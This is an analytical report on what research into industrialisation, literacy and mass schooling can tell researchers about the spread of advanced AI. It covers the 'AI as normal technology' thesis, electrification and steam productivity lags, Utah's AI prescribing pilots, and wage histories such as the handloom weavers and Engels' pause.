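# Studying the spread of advanced AI: what research on industrialisation, literacy and mass schooling can and cannot offer

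## What is being compared, and what a historical model can do

As artificial intelligence spreads through workplaces, schools and public offices, a growing body of research examines how far it will go, whom it will help or harm, and how institutions should respond. Much of this research draws on historical comparisons. Economists compare AI with steam and electricity, others compare it with writing and print, and still others look to the century in which European states set out to put every child in a classroom. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, including growth, income distribution, decision-making power and the dynamics of the transition. Several of the nine challenges also arose during industrialisation, for example in Manchester in 1840.

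Someone planning a study of AI's spread in late 2026 must decide what to count, whom to compare, how many years to follow them, and which official or manager should be able to use the answer. Research on earlier transformations could help with any of these decisions. It might supply a measure, a mechanism to look for, a sense of how long to wait before concluding that nothing has happened, or a warning about a policy that failed elsewhere. It could also mislead on any of them if AI differs from the precedent in a relevant way.

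### Terms

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared this with three other definitions, judged all four somewhat ambiguous, and proposed a scale. On that scale, "narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. This report uses "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense, which is at the top of the scale, to mean AI whose effects on the economy and society would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Software that drafts a shop's letters falls far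 short of this. Systems that did most of the paid work in a town, so that its families had to live by some other means, would be the kind of thing Karnofsky meant. His definition compares only the size of the change with that of past revolutions, and leaves open whether it would come about in the same way.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice through a population over time, as when smartphones spread from a few owners to nearly every household. It often follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Adoption is the decision by one person, firm or state to start using the technology, as when a dental practice buys its first subscription to a transcription service. Intensity of use is how much an adopter uses the technology afterwards, such as how many appointments the practice transcribes each week.

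Many more people use AI than use it heavily. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on a quarterly survey of American adults, reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, yet AI assisted only 6.3% of work hours. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives themselves use it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Whether AI has "spread" depends a good deal on which of these figures a researcher uses.

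A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example, since it can power a lamp, a lathe or a dialysis machine. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such technologies with the light bulb, which raised output per hour as it spread but stopped adding to growth once the market was saturated. An OECD study concludes that generative AI appears to have the defining traits of a general-purpose technology.

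Complementary investment means the new skills, workplaces, rules and equipment that a technology needs before it brings benefits. A family that buys an electric car, for example, also needs somewhere to charge it. With AI, people may lack permission or confidence more than equipment. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the economists behind the American survey, compares actual use with the use predicted by common measures of a job's "exposure" to AI. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at a rate of 16.8%, against a predicted 61%, and other occupations centred on sensitive records also use it less than predicted.

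### Three precedents, different in kind

Industrialisation changed production. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date Britain's industrial revolution from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. They place a turn to large-scale use of coal between 1770 and 1800, and the application of steam to textiles and railways between 1825 and 1850. They also point out that scholars do not agree that steam, or any other single technology, produced the change alone; clusters of technologies seem to have produced it, together with other conditions in society. Steam, a general-purpose technology, is therefore a separate precedent from industrialisation, which changed a whole society that had steam and much else. Writers on AI often move from one to the other within a paragraph.

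Literacy is a skill that each person has to learn, so an employer cannot install it overnight, and people keep it when they change jobs. Its history is also far longer. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, dates writing to about 3200 BCE and the printing press to the 1450s. For centuries after that, most people in most countries could not read. In England, brides and grooms had to sign or mark the marriage register from 1754. Roughly six in ten men and fewer than four in ten women signed their names in the 1750s, and nearly everyone did by 1900, about 150 years later. Signatures are a crude measure of literacy, since some people who could sign could do little more. The evidence for other places is patchier. Cappelli (2023), in *Human capital in Europe, 1830s–1930s*, reports that a lack of detailed and comparable data still blocks research on parts of the subject.

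Mass schooling, meaning schooling provided for, and usually required of, all children under state authority, is an institution that somebody had to legislate for, pay for and staff. European governments began to take responsibility for schooling in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to EHNE's *State and School in Europe (Nineteenth–Twenty-first Century)*. In England the first government grant for school buildings came in 1833 and general compulsory attendance in 1880. France took about as long, from an 1833 law obliging communes to keep a primary school to the laws of 1881 and 1882 that made primary education free and compulsory. Compulsory attendance tended to come late. Westberg surveyed the school acts of nineteenth-century Europe and found that they promoted basic schooling more than compulsory schooling, drew on a mixture of revenues, and often left churches or municipalities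 to run the schools.

These differences affect which methods a researcher can borrow. A study modelled on industrialisation counts machines, output and wages, and its natural unit is the firm. A study modelled on literacy tests what individuals can do and whether they do it. A study modelled on mass schooling examines statutes, budgets and enrolment registers. AI partly resembles all three, because firms buy it as a tool, people use it well or badly, and governments may decide to provide it as a service. Some scholars also class AI as a social technology, a means of organising relations among people, like a market or a bureaucracy.

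### From analogy to model

An analogy is a claim that two things are alike in some respect. Carroll and Sørensen (2024) observe that analogies are popular in business strategy even though many logicians rate them a weak form of argument. Makrehchi's essay, for example, likens AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to the past fifty years of computing in its continuity. It also compares the new habit of typing prompts to the railway timetable and standardised time. That comparison may well be apt, but a researcher can do little with it because nothing observed next year would count against it.

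A historical model is an account of a past change that names a mechanism and the conditions under which it works, so that a researcher can test it on a new case. Four tests, drawn up for this comparison and not taken from the literature, separate a usable model from a suggestive likeness:

1. The model names a mechanism: who did what, and why that produced the result.
2. The conditions that the mechanism needed also hold for AI.
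3. The model yields a prediction that someone can check, early enough for the answer to be of use.
4. The prediction bears on a decision that someone must take.

A common claim about electrification is that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the building and the work around them. The mechanism is clear enough. The claim also predicts that, among firms with the same AI tools, those that have redesigned jobs will show gains and the rest will not. It bears on real choices, such as how a hospital board divides a budget between software licences and staff training. The model therefore passes three tests. The second test is harder, and whether the model passes it is a research question. Rebuilding a factory was slow and expensive, and electric motors could not help plan it. AI systems, by contrast, run on computers that most offices already own, and they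 can do some of the redesign themselves.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not by itself imply a growth path that data could contradict. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey show in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that only the early theories of such technologies predicted an inevitable slowdown in growth or a later surge, and that theorists had designed them to do so. In later models, a general-purpose technology can revive growth without either.

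There is a serious case that tests like these are too strict. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and argues that critics who list the differences miss the comparison's purpose, which is to give people a vocabulary, show them what will not work, and make ambitious proposals possible to discuss. None of these uses requires a close match. One of Hatz's examples is the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to entrench American dominance. Writers on AI conclude from it that rivals will reject an agreement that locks in one country's lead.

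Hatz is right about vocabulary and imagination, and a precedent can be useful for both without passing any of the four tests. But the warnings do need testing. The Baruch lesson is persuasive because it contains a mechanism (states refuse deals that freeze a rival's advantage), and one can ask whether that mechanism operates between today's AI powers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a precedent in this narrower way. It cites the record of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding policy, but disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share those companies' motives or will follow their path. It draws only a lesson about transparency, which legislators can act on.

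### Few cases, hindsight and survivors

Three precedents are a small sample, and they are not independent. In England, factories, majority literacy and compulsory schooling all arrived within about a century and a half, and each affected the others. Hatz collects similar complaints from the nuclear literature: there is only one case, nobody can rerun it with a factor removed, and the surviving record may be biased. An essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2016) argues that new evidence keeps producing competing interpretations of the past, and that the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities.

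Hindsight makes a technology's path look more obvious than it was. Bekar and colleagues remark that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no agreed date for the change, and that its rise came as a surprise. An economist who measures the computer's spread from 1950 is relying on knowledge that nobody had at the time.

The third hazard is selection. Lists of general-purpose technologies contain steam, railways, electricity and the computer, all of which succeeded. Bekar and colleagues mention a candidate that did not, the hydrogen fuel cell, which had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough for wide use. An average over the successes shows only how fast technologies spread when they do spread. This bias now matters less for predicting whether AI will be widely adopted, which is no longer in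 doubt, since about two in five American workers use it in a given week. It still distorts guesses about how much change AI will bring just as much as before, because historians seldom write about technologies that everyone adopted but that changed rather little, such as the felt-tipped pen.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a method for officials to test historical analogies. According to Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), decision-makers first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers an analogy, they list similarities and differences, and May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. One of Neustadt and May's cases is Harry Truman, who recalled Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria in the 1930s when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking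 in Time*, a summary for military planners, notes that the differences between 1950 and the 1930s become more glaring once one compares the local, global and domestic settings. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, John F. Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies. They kept the one with Pearl Harbor, which was a reason not to launch a surprise air strike, and dropped those with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

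Applied to AI, the exercise gives something like this:

| Precedent | Likenesses to AI | Differences from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialisation | Machines take over paid tasks; firms may have to reorganise before they gain; a few owners hold the costly equipment | AI takes on mental work more than physical work; it reaches users over existing networks; it changes within months |
| Literacy | It is useful in most occupations; people improve with practice; access alone does not ensure use | A reader keeps the skill, while a supplier can alter or withdraw an AI system; reading takes years to learn; an AI system does part of the work itself |
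| Mass schooling | Governments must decide who pays; rival states watch one another; local bodies carry out national plans | States could compel attendance, while most use of AI is voluntary; private companies supply most AI; a school system outlasts many generations of software |

The lists help expose presumptions, though they do not settle anything by themselves and someone else would fill in a few cells differently. Neustadt and May then had officials ask what new evidence would change each presumption, which they called Alexander's Question. The electrification model presumes that the gains from AI depend on firms reorganising their work. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. This is consistent with the model, but also with executives not yet seeing the gains,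 or with the tools of those years not being much help. Comparing firms that redesigned their work with similar firms that only bought the software would begin to distinguish these explanations, and large gains at the second group would count heavily against the model.

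## The view that AI will spread slowly, as steam and electricity did

Much of the recent interest in steam and electricity as guides to AI comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy and society, but that this will take decades. The word "normal" allows for large effects, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species that determines its own future.

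*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the thesis in September 2025. A long causal chain runs from a more capable model to any effect on society, and people make decisions all along it. Benefits and harms come when somebody deploys AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Many of the limits on AI's power are also external to the AI. A drug trial, for example, has to last long enough to show whether patients recover, however good the software that chose the drug. A system that improves its own design does not remove such limits. If that is right, the argument holds even if the technology progresses very fast.

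### Stages and speed limits

In slides summarising *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into stages, each with its own measure and speed limits.

The first stage is the development of methods, such as large language models, which researchers measure with benchmarks. Herding limits progress at this stage because researchers concentrate on the idea that is currently working and neglect others that might work better.

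Applications, such as a code editor with AI built in, come next. The suitable measure is an uplift study, which compares people who have the tool with people who do not. A model that gets a task right nine times in ten makes an impressive demonstration, but a company will struggle to sell it for work in which an error could lead to a lawsuit. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass, although lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering bar exam questions.

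Then individuals begin to use the products, which surveys can track. It takes people time to learn what a tool is good for and when to distrust it, and they have reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Adaptation comes last, when organisations change their structure and business models and legislatures change the law. Economic statistics should not move much before this stage.

Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back the next round of invention, because AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades because they needed years on real roads to encounter rare situations. The argument works well for driving but is weaker for programming or mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer and a system can practise without waiting for customers.

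Radiology is one case that supports the argument. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and does not attribute the expected growth to some skill that the software lacks.

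### The dynamo and the factory

The claim about organisations relies on *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short paper by the Stanford economic historian Paul David (1990). It addresses a puzzle of the late 1980s, when productivity growth was poor even though firms had bought many computers. The economist Robert Solow had joked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David traced an earlier general-purpose engine, the electric dynamo, from the first power stations to its effect on output, and asked whether anyone in 1900 could have made the same joke about dynamos.

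Central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached half around 1920, and the large productivity gains in manufacturing came in the following decade, some forty years after the first stations opened.

The reason lies in how a steam-powered factory worked. One large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the building, which often had several storeys, had to be strong enough to hold the shafting. The engine, shaft and belts all had to run even if only one loom was in use, and a repair to the shaft stopped all work.

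The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this arrangement. They replaced the engine with a motor, or gave each group of machines a motor and a shorter shaft, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came from putting a small motor on every machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

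That usually meant a new building, and a mill owner with a sound old one had no good reason to pull it down. Fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway were among the first to change over. Architects and engineers also had to work out, industry by industry, how to design a factory for electricity. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors.

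### Steam's late contribution

With steam the delay was longer. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured it by growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. For steam engines the sum has two parts:

- the share of national income earned by steam engines, multiplied by the yearly growth of steam horsepower per worker;
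- the yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of national income.

A new technology can be spectacular and still add little to economic growth while it is a small part of the economy. If one household doubles its income in a village of 250 equally prosperous households, the village's total income rises by only 0.4%. Between 1800 and 1830, income from steam engines was about 0.4% of British national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two (0.004 × 3.9) gives steam's contribution to growth, about 0.02 percentage points a year. Between 1870 and 1910 horsepower per worker grew at the same rate, but income from steam engines was now 2.2% of national income, so steam contributed about 0.09 points a year (0.022 × 3.9), about five times as much.

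The saving from cheaper power works in a similar way. In constant prices, a year's supply of one horsepower cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Across 9.66 million horsepower the saving comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national income, which over forty years is 0.05 points a year. Crafts then added railways and steamships:

| Period | Steam engines' share of national income (%) | Growth of steam horsepower per worker (% a year) | Contribution of engines, railways and steamships to productivity growth (points a year) |
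|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his engine in 1769, about eighty years before its main effect. In 1830 steam still supplied no more power than water, at 165,000 horsepower each, and in 1870 almost half of all steam power was still in mining and cotton. Railways were quicker. The first major line opened in 1830, and railways made their largest contribution, 0.26 points a year, between 1850 and 1870.

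Crafts notes two limits of the method. It measures how much steam contributed to growth, but not how much slower growth would have been without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else. It also leaves out spillovers, such as the gains to manufacturers who could cluster together once better engines made larger works practical. Crafts thinks including these would only strengthen the finding that steam's effect came late.

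The two studies give different reasons for the delay. David attributes it to the time people took to reorganise, since factory owners had good electric motors but unsuitable buildings. Crafts attributes it to the steam engine itself, which was not yet good enough. Watt's design burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour, and only the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century reduced this to 5 pounds. In a Manchester mill, one horsepower for a year cost as much in 1830 as in 1800.

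If an immature technology causes the lag, a technology that improves quickly should have a short one. Crafts remarks that steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. If unsuitable organisations cause the lag, better AI models shorten it only as far as they help organisations change. The slow-diffusion view of AI therefore depends much more on David's explanation than on Crafts's.

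Narayanan applies similar arithmetic to AI. In early figures, generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours. From this, the slides derive a rise in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI raises a worker's output in an assisted hour by 25%. At the 6.3% of hours recorded in mid-2026, the same multiplier gives a rise of about 1.6%. That is roughly 0.45 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, slightly more than steam contributed in its best period. The 25% is only an assumption, and workers may not use the time they save to produce more. On the other hand, a measure of assisted hours misses work that AI does unattended. The small share of assisted hours was therefore a good reason to expect little from AI at first, but this reason weakens as the share rises.

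### Adoption by information and learning

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Lee Vinsel, 2026) approaches the subject through the study of how people use technologies. At a conference of intellectual historians in November 2026, Vinsel called the adoption of generative AI so far totally normal, even boring. Drawing on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, Vinsel describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people then learn. Hype leads people to experiment. A few early adopters, such as the historians who already use AI on large archives, show colleagues what is possible. Others try it, keep what works and stop using the rest. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to explain.

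This is a persuasive description of the order of events, and researchers can check it. If it is right, people will take up AI after seeing someone in their own trade use it, and many will try it and stop. It is much less informative about speed. News of a useful trick can spread through a profession in an afternoon, and a tool that can explain itself may need little teaching, so adoption could follow the usual sequence and still be fast. Vinsel also observes that when managers impose a tool, they are really the ones adopting it. One such decision can cover thousands of employees who would otherwise have waited.

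### Utah's prescribing pilot

In medicine, an institution has set the pace directly. In autumn 2026 Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne, at a starting price of $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

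The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before this began. The state's rule about who must review the system's work is what holds it back. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of AI Policy cannot relax such rules without the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry.

Other institutions have objected. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for suspending an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs replace continuous human review with intermittent review. Federal law may also be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law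 professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal clearance, a requirement no state can waive.

All this fits the slow-diffusion view, except that Utah's institutions, which do set the pace, have so far moved in a matter of months. The legislature created the AI office in 2024, the renewals pilot started in January 2026, and a system was writing first prescriptions by that autumn. The early stages also end after a set number of patients rather than a fixed period. In another pilot, with a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over 250 requests and then more than 99% over the next 1,000. A popular service could handle that many requests in weeks.

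### Does software need a new factory?

Firms adopting AI have to reorganise their work to get the most from it, much as factories had to be rebuilt for electricity. An insurer that gives its claims handlers a chatbot but keeps the same forms and the same four signatures is in roughly the same position as the mill owner who attached a motor to the old shaft. Its staff write letters faster, but the letters still have to wait for signatures. To gain more, the insurer has to decide which claims no person needs to see and who is responsible for mistakes. Few people know how to do this well, just as few architects in 1900 knew how to lay out an electric factory.

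David's explanation depends heavily on owners waiting for costly plant to wear out, because a mill owner who scrapped a sound mill lost what it was worth. The wait should be shorter for AI where there is no such plant to replace. An insurer, for example, can try a new procedure on a tenth of its claims and go back if the results are bad, and a competitor with no old procedures can start up on rented computers. The exceptions are places where AI has to run physical equipment, or where a hospital's old records system costs nearly as much to replace as a mill.

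Computers are the nearest precedent for AI, and they were quicker than steam or electricity. Crafts cites estimates that information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain, and 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001. That surge came about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Crafts suggests that the real paradox was that people had expected so much of computers. Some sceptics argued that computers and electrification had little in common, and David later answered them with further evidence for the parallel.

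Narayanan answers the point about software with the example of the internet. It now mediates most knowledge work, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning. Yet its effects on productivity were small, most jobs survived, and the change took a few decades. The internet is a better comparison than the dynamo, but those decades included laying the cables and putting a computer in every office, which nobody has to do again for AI. The other reply is that external limits still apply. Courts, clinical trials and the growth of customers' trust do not speed up because a product can be downloaded. That seems right, and it suggests that the lag will differ greatly between, say, advertising and surgery, so a single figure for "AI" would not mean much.

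The length of a lag also depends on the starting date. Steam's lag was eighty years counting from Watt, but nearly 140 counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712. A forty-year lag for AI would end in 2052 if it began with the neural network breakthroughs of 2012, but would have ended in 1996 if it began with the founding of the field in 1956.

### What would change the authors' minds

The original essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. A prediction should be possible to prove wrong, but in the guide Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of the thesis is its account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact. They call this a very weak claim and say that many readers find it almost tautological. In restating the thesis, they give no date or share of working hours that would lead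 them to abandon it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are at least consistent in not tying their thesis to the performance of any one model. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in "AI as Normal Technology" rose, they told the essay's new admirers that they might have misunderstood it, since the thesis never depended on one model being poor. By the same reasoning, an astonishing model would not refute it either. They justify stating something close to a tautology by pointing to the rival view, in which superintelligent AI escapes the limits that slowed earlier technologies. They observe that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own obvious. They accept that parts of the framework may need revision one day, but think nobody can usefully anticipate this now, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity.

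In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that no one can predict the social effects of AI even three to five years ahead. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. His 2021 forecasts were eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. If social effects are that hard to predict, it is also hard to predict that AI will take "decades" to spread. The two claims are compatible if "decades" describes only how fast institutions can move, and not what they will do, but the prediction then depends on the evidence about institutions.

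Some of that evidence could arrive soon. The stages imply that gains should appear first on benchmarks, then in uplift studies, surveys and finally economic statistics, with delays that do not shrink much as models improve. David's mechanism implies that new firms should gain from AI well before old ones in the same trade, as the growing industries did with electric motors. If old firms gained just as quickly without changing how they work, or if the delays fell from years to months across many industries, the historical argument would be much less convincing, whether or not the weaker thesis held. In regulated work, one test will come in October 2027, when Utah's acne pilot ends and the state has to decide whether to stop, extend the trial or make the arrangement permanent. By then, other states will have had a year to copy it.

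## The view that the main lesson of industrialisation concerns wages and power

David and Crafts asked when steam and electricity raised output. Other scholars of industrialisation ask who received the extra output, and how long workers replaced by machines waited for a share. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson ask the same questions about AI in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). They argue against the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the belief that whatever raises output per worker will eventually raise wages too. The economist David Ricardo held this belief and then gave it up. The historian E. P. Thompson, writing in the 1960s, examined who controlled the working day, a subject Ricardo had mostly left out.

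### Why Ricardo changed his mind

The first edition of Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy*, in 1817, mentioned no harm to workers from machinery. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. In a new chapter of the third edition, in 1821, he said that his opinions had changed considerably. He wrote in a letter that June that if machines could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

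Ricardo had known the argument for years. John Barton, another writer on political economy, put it to him in a letter in 1817, and Ricardo rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore think that events persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief when the handloom weavers' protests were at their height. In the Peterloo Massacre that August, the authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. The evidence is circumstantial, as Acemoglu and Johnson more or less admit, since nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind. Other economic historians think that in the new chapter Ricardo still expected machines to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

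### What happened to the weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning the raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered mules cut it to 300 by about 1795.

The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, mostly in people's homes. As the economic historian Robert Allen describes in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, demand for handloom weavers rose sharply, and their earnings rose with it. By later accounts, a weaver in the best years could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn and took little money to enter, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. This growth in earnings and employment was good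 evidence for Ricardo's early optimism.

In 1806 these weavers earned 240 old pence (one pound) a week, about twice the 121 pence earned by the 90,000 workers in cotton factories. By 1820 there were 240,000 weavers earning 99 pence and 126,000 factory workers earning 124. The average for the whole industry had fallen from 200 pence to 108, although cotton was the fastest-growing industry in Britain. By 1830 weavers earned 75 pence. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

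Some weavers stayed at the loom because they hated the idea of factory discipline. Most had little choice, because the factories were not yet hiring enough people, owners of weaving sheds preferred to hire women and children, who could be paid less, and no other trade in Lancashire was booming.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' wages, but the dates only partly fit. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when only 11,000 people worked in factory weaving. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, a power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom. Most of the fall in wages therefore came before machines did much of the weaving. Overcrowding probably explains a good deal of the fall, since another 56,000 people entered the trade while pay more than halved. The power loom then made recovery impossible, and by 1850 only 40,000 handloom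 weavers remained.

If that is right, automation can harm workers in jobs that no machine has yet taken over. Suppose AI reduces the demand for translators and many of them retrain as teaching assistants. A study of translators' pay might find little effect, even though teaching assistants' pay had fallen.

### The spinners whom the wage series leave out

The first half of the story may also be too optimistic. Acemoglu and Johnson follow older historians in saying that spinners who lost their work soon found other jobs as trade grew. The Cambridge historian Ben Schneider disagrees in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Around 1770, hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, nearly all of them women. The textile factories that replaced them employed less than 1% of the population even in 1851, and more than half of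 those workers were men and boys.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared surveys of working life from around 1770 and 1797 with the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to a government commission in 1834. In 1834, 34% of parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported none. Among the places that appear in both the earliest and the latest surveys, only one had little or irregular work for women around 1770, but half did by the 1830s. Changes in farming may account for part of this, but several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked.

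Many of these women had spun between harvests and had no formal occupation. Average wage series exclude people who no longer earn a wage, which is one reason economists overlooked these women for so long.

### Two conditions for higher wages

Acemoglu and Johnson's argument relies on the theoretical distinction between average productivity, which is output per worker, and marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. Wages tend to follow marginal productivity, and automation can lower it while raising the average. Suppose ten people at a parcel depot sort 10,000 parcels a day. The owner installs a machine, keeps two people to watch it, and now handles 12,000. Output per worker has risen from 1,000 parcels to 6,000, but a third person would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one.

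Wages can still rise if demand for labour grows somewhere else. If parcels became cheaper to send, people might send many more of them and firms might hire more drivers, much as cheap yarn led to more work for weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. They find few such tasks in Britain before the railways of the 1830s and think these tasks became widespread only after about 1850, when industry began to employ many more people in design, repair and clerical work.

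Their second condition is that workers have enough power to claim a share. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote. The law kept workers from bargaining together, while factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire anyone who had left a neighbour's mill. Thompson's history also describes workers' loss of control over their work, which wage figures omit. Weavers at home had decided when to start and stop, and families worked around the loom, where "work did not prevent conversation or singing". In the factory the owner set the hours and the pace. Losing that control was a harm in itself, and it also weakened workers' bargaining position on pay. Wider voting rights and legal trade unions later gave workers more power.

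Acemoglu and Johnson argue that none of this was inevitable, because owners and inventors chose what to build and how to run it. They think the same is true of AI, which could give nurses and electricians better information for solving problems, or mainly replace and monitor people.

A weakness of the model is that new tasks and workers' power both grew after 1850, so the British case cannot show how much each mattered. Researchers who already know what happened to wages can also easily notice new tasks where wages rose and conclude that they were missing where wages did not. To test the claim on AI, researchers need to count new tasks before looking at pay.

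### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) describes the decades when British wages lagged behind output. It names them after Friedrich Engels, who was writing *The Condition of the Working Class in England* around the time wages began to recover. On the figures Allen used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. In the worst stretch, from 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

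Allen explains both phases without mentioning bargaining power. The new inventions needed mills, machines, and houses for the people who moved to work in them. Capital and labour could not easily replace each other. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2, so when labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms use only about 2% more capital per worker. Better technology therefore raised output only as fast as people invested in the buildings and equipment.

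Workers on average saved nothing, so the money had to come from the rich. Capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents:

investment = (0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × rents' share) × national income

Because capital was scarce and in demand, profits' share of national income roughly doubled, from a fifth to two fifths. Saving out of profits then rose from about 4% of national income to about 8%. By the middle of the nineteenth century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with output. The model reproduced the timing of the changes between 1770 and 1860, which is a reasonable check because Allen had fitted it only to the division of income in those two years.

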